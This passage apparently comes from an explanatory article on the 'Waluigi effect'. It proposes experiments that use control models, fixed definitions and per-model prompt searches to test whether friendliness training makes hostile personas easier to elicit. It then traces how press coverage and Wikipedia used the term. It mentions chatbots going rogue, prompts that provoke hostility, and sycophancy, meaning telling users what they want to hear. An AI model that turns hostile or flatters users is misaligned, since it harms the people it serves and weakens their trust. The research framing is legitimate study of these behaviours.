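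A rise to 75% wouldn't be enough to show a Waluigi effect, because an assistant might produce hostility on request simply from having learned to do what people ask. A good test would include a control model that had learned to follow instructions from a similar amount of data with nothing about friendliness in it. Only the difference between the friendly assistant and this control could count as a Waluigi effect. Researchers could also avoid instructions by writing friendly and hostile replies in advance and comparing the probabilities each model gives them within the same script.

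The researchers would need to define the opposite persona before seeing any results, since almost any bad behaviour can look like the opposite of something afterwards. Measuring unrelated faults would also help. If training for friendliness made a model easier to turn hostile, but also easier to turn careless or long-winded, the cause would probably be that the model had become easier to steer in general, not that it had a hidden opposite persona. Because one prompt may happen to suit one model, the researchers should search for the most effective prompt for each model, using the same number of attempts.

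The choice of property also matters, because the effect should be weaker for simple traits such as kindness, as the forum post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* also argues. A company's detailed content policy would be a better choice, because hardly any text on the internet describes a character who follows it or one who deliberately breaks it. The effect, if it is real, should be stronger for such a policy. A test on kindness alone could find no effect without refuting most of Nardo's idea.

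Testing Nardo's attractor conjecture would take a different experiment, which a model could pass even if it failed the other one. Researchers would run long conversations without trying to provoke the model and record how often it turns hostile and how often it then recovers.

The materials for the basic comparison already exist. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO in the open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. It also includes sibling models, trained from the same base by a different route, which a Waluigi study could use as controls. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, isn't the opposite of a property that developers train for and may even be a side effect of training for approval, but the same design would work with friendliness and hostility.

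### The effect in the press and on Wikipedia

The term had spread beyond research within three months of Nardo's post. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote that it had become "a stand-in for a certain type of interaction with A.I.", meaning a chatbot that goes rogue. This use leaves out Nardo's causal claim, so Bing Chat's rudeness would count as an example regardless of how Microsoft had trained it.

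Wikipedia's article *Waluigi effect* combined the two meanings. It described a model that goes rogue, and it also presented as a principle the claim that training a model for a desired property makes the opposite easier to elicit. Its three references were a 2023 conference paper by Bereska and Gavves, a Wired article and a Fortune article, and it did not cite Nardo's essay. The article also said that the term first referred to hostile answers about fictional characters whose stories involve villainy, which is not how Nardo defined it.

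In October 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed to merge the article on the Waluigi effect into the one on AI alignment instead of deleting it. The AI alignment article now covers the effect in a single paragraph, which still presents the claim about training as a principle.
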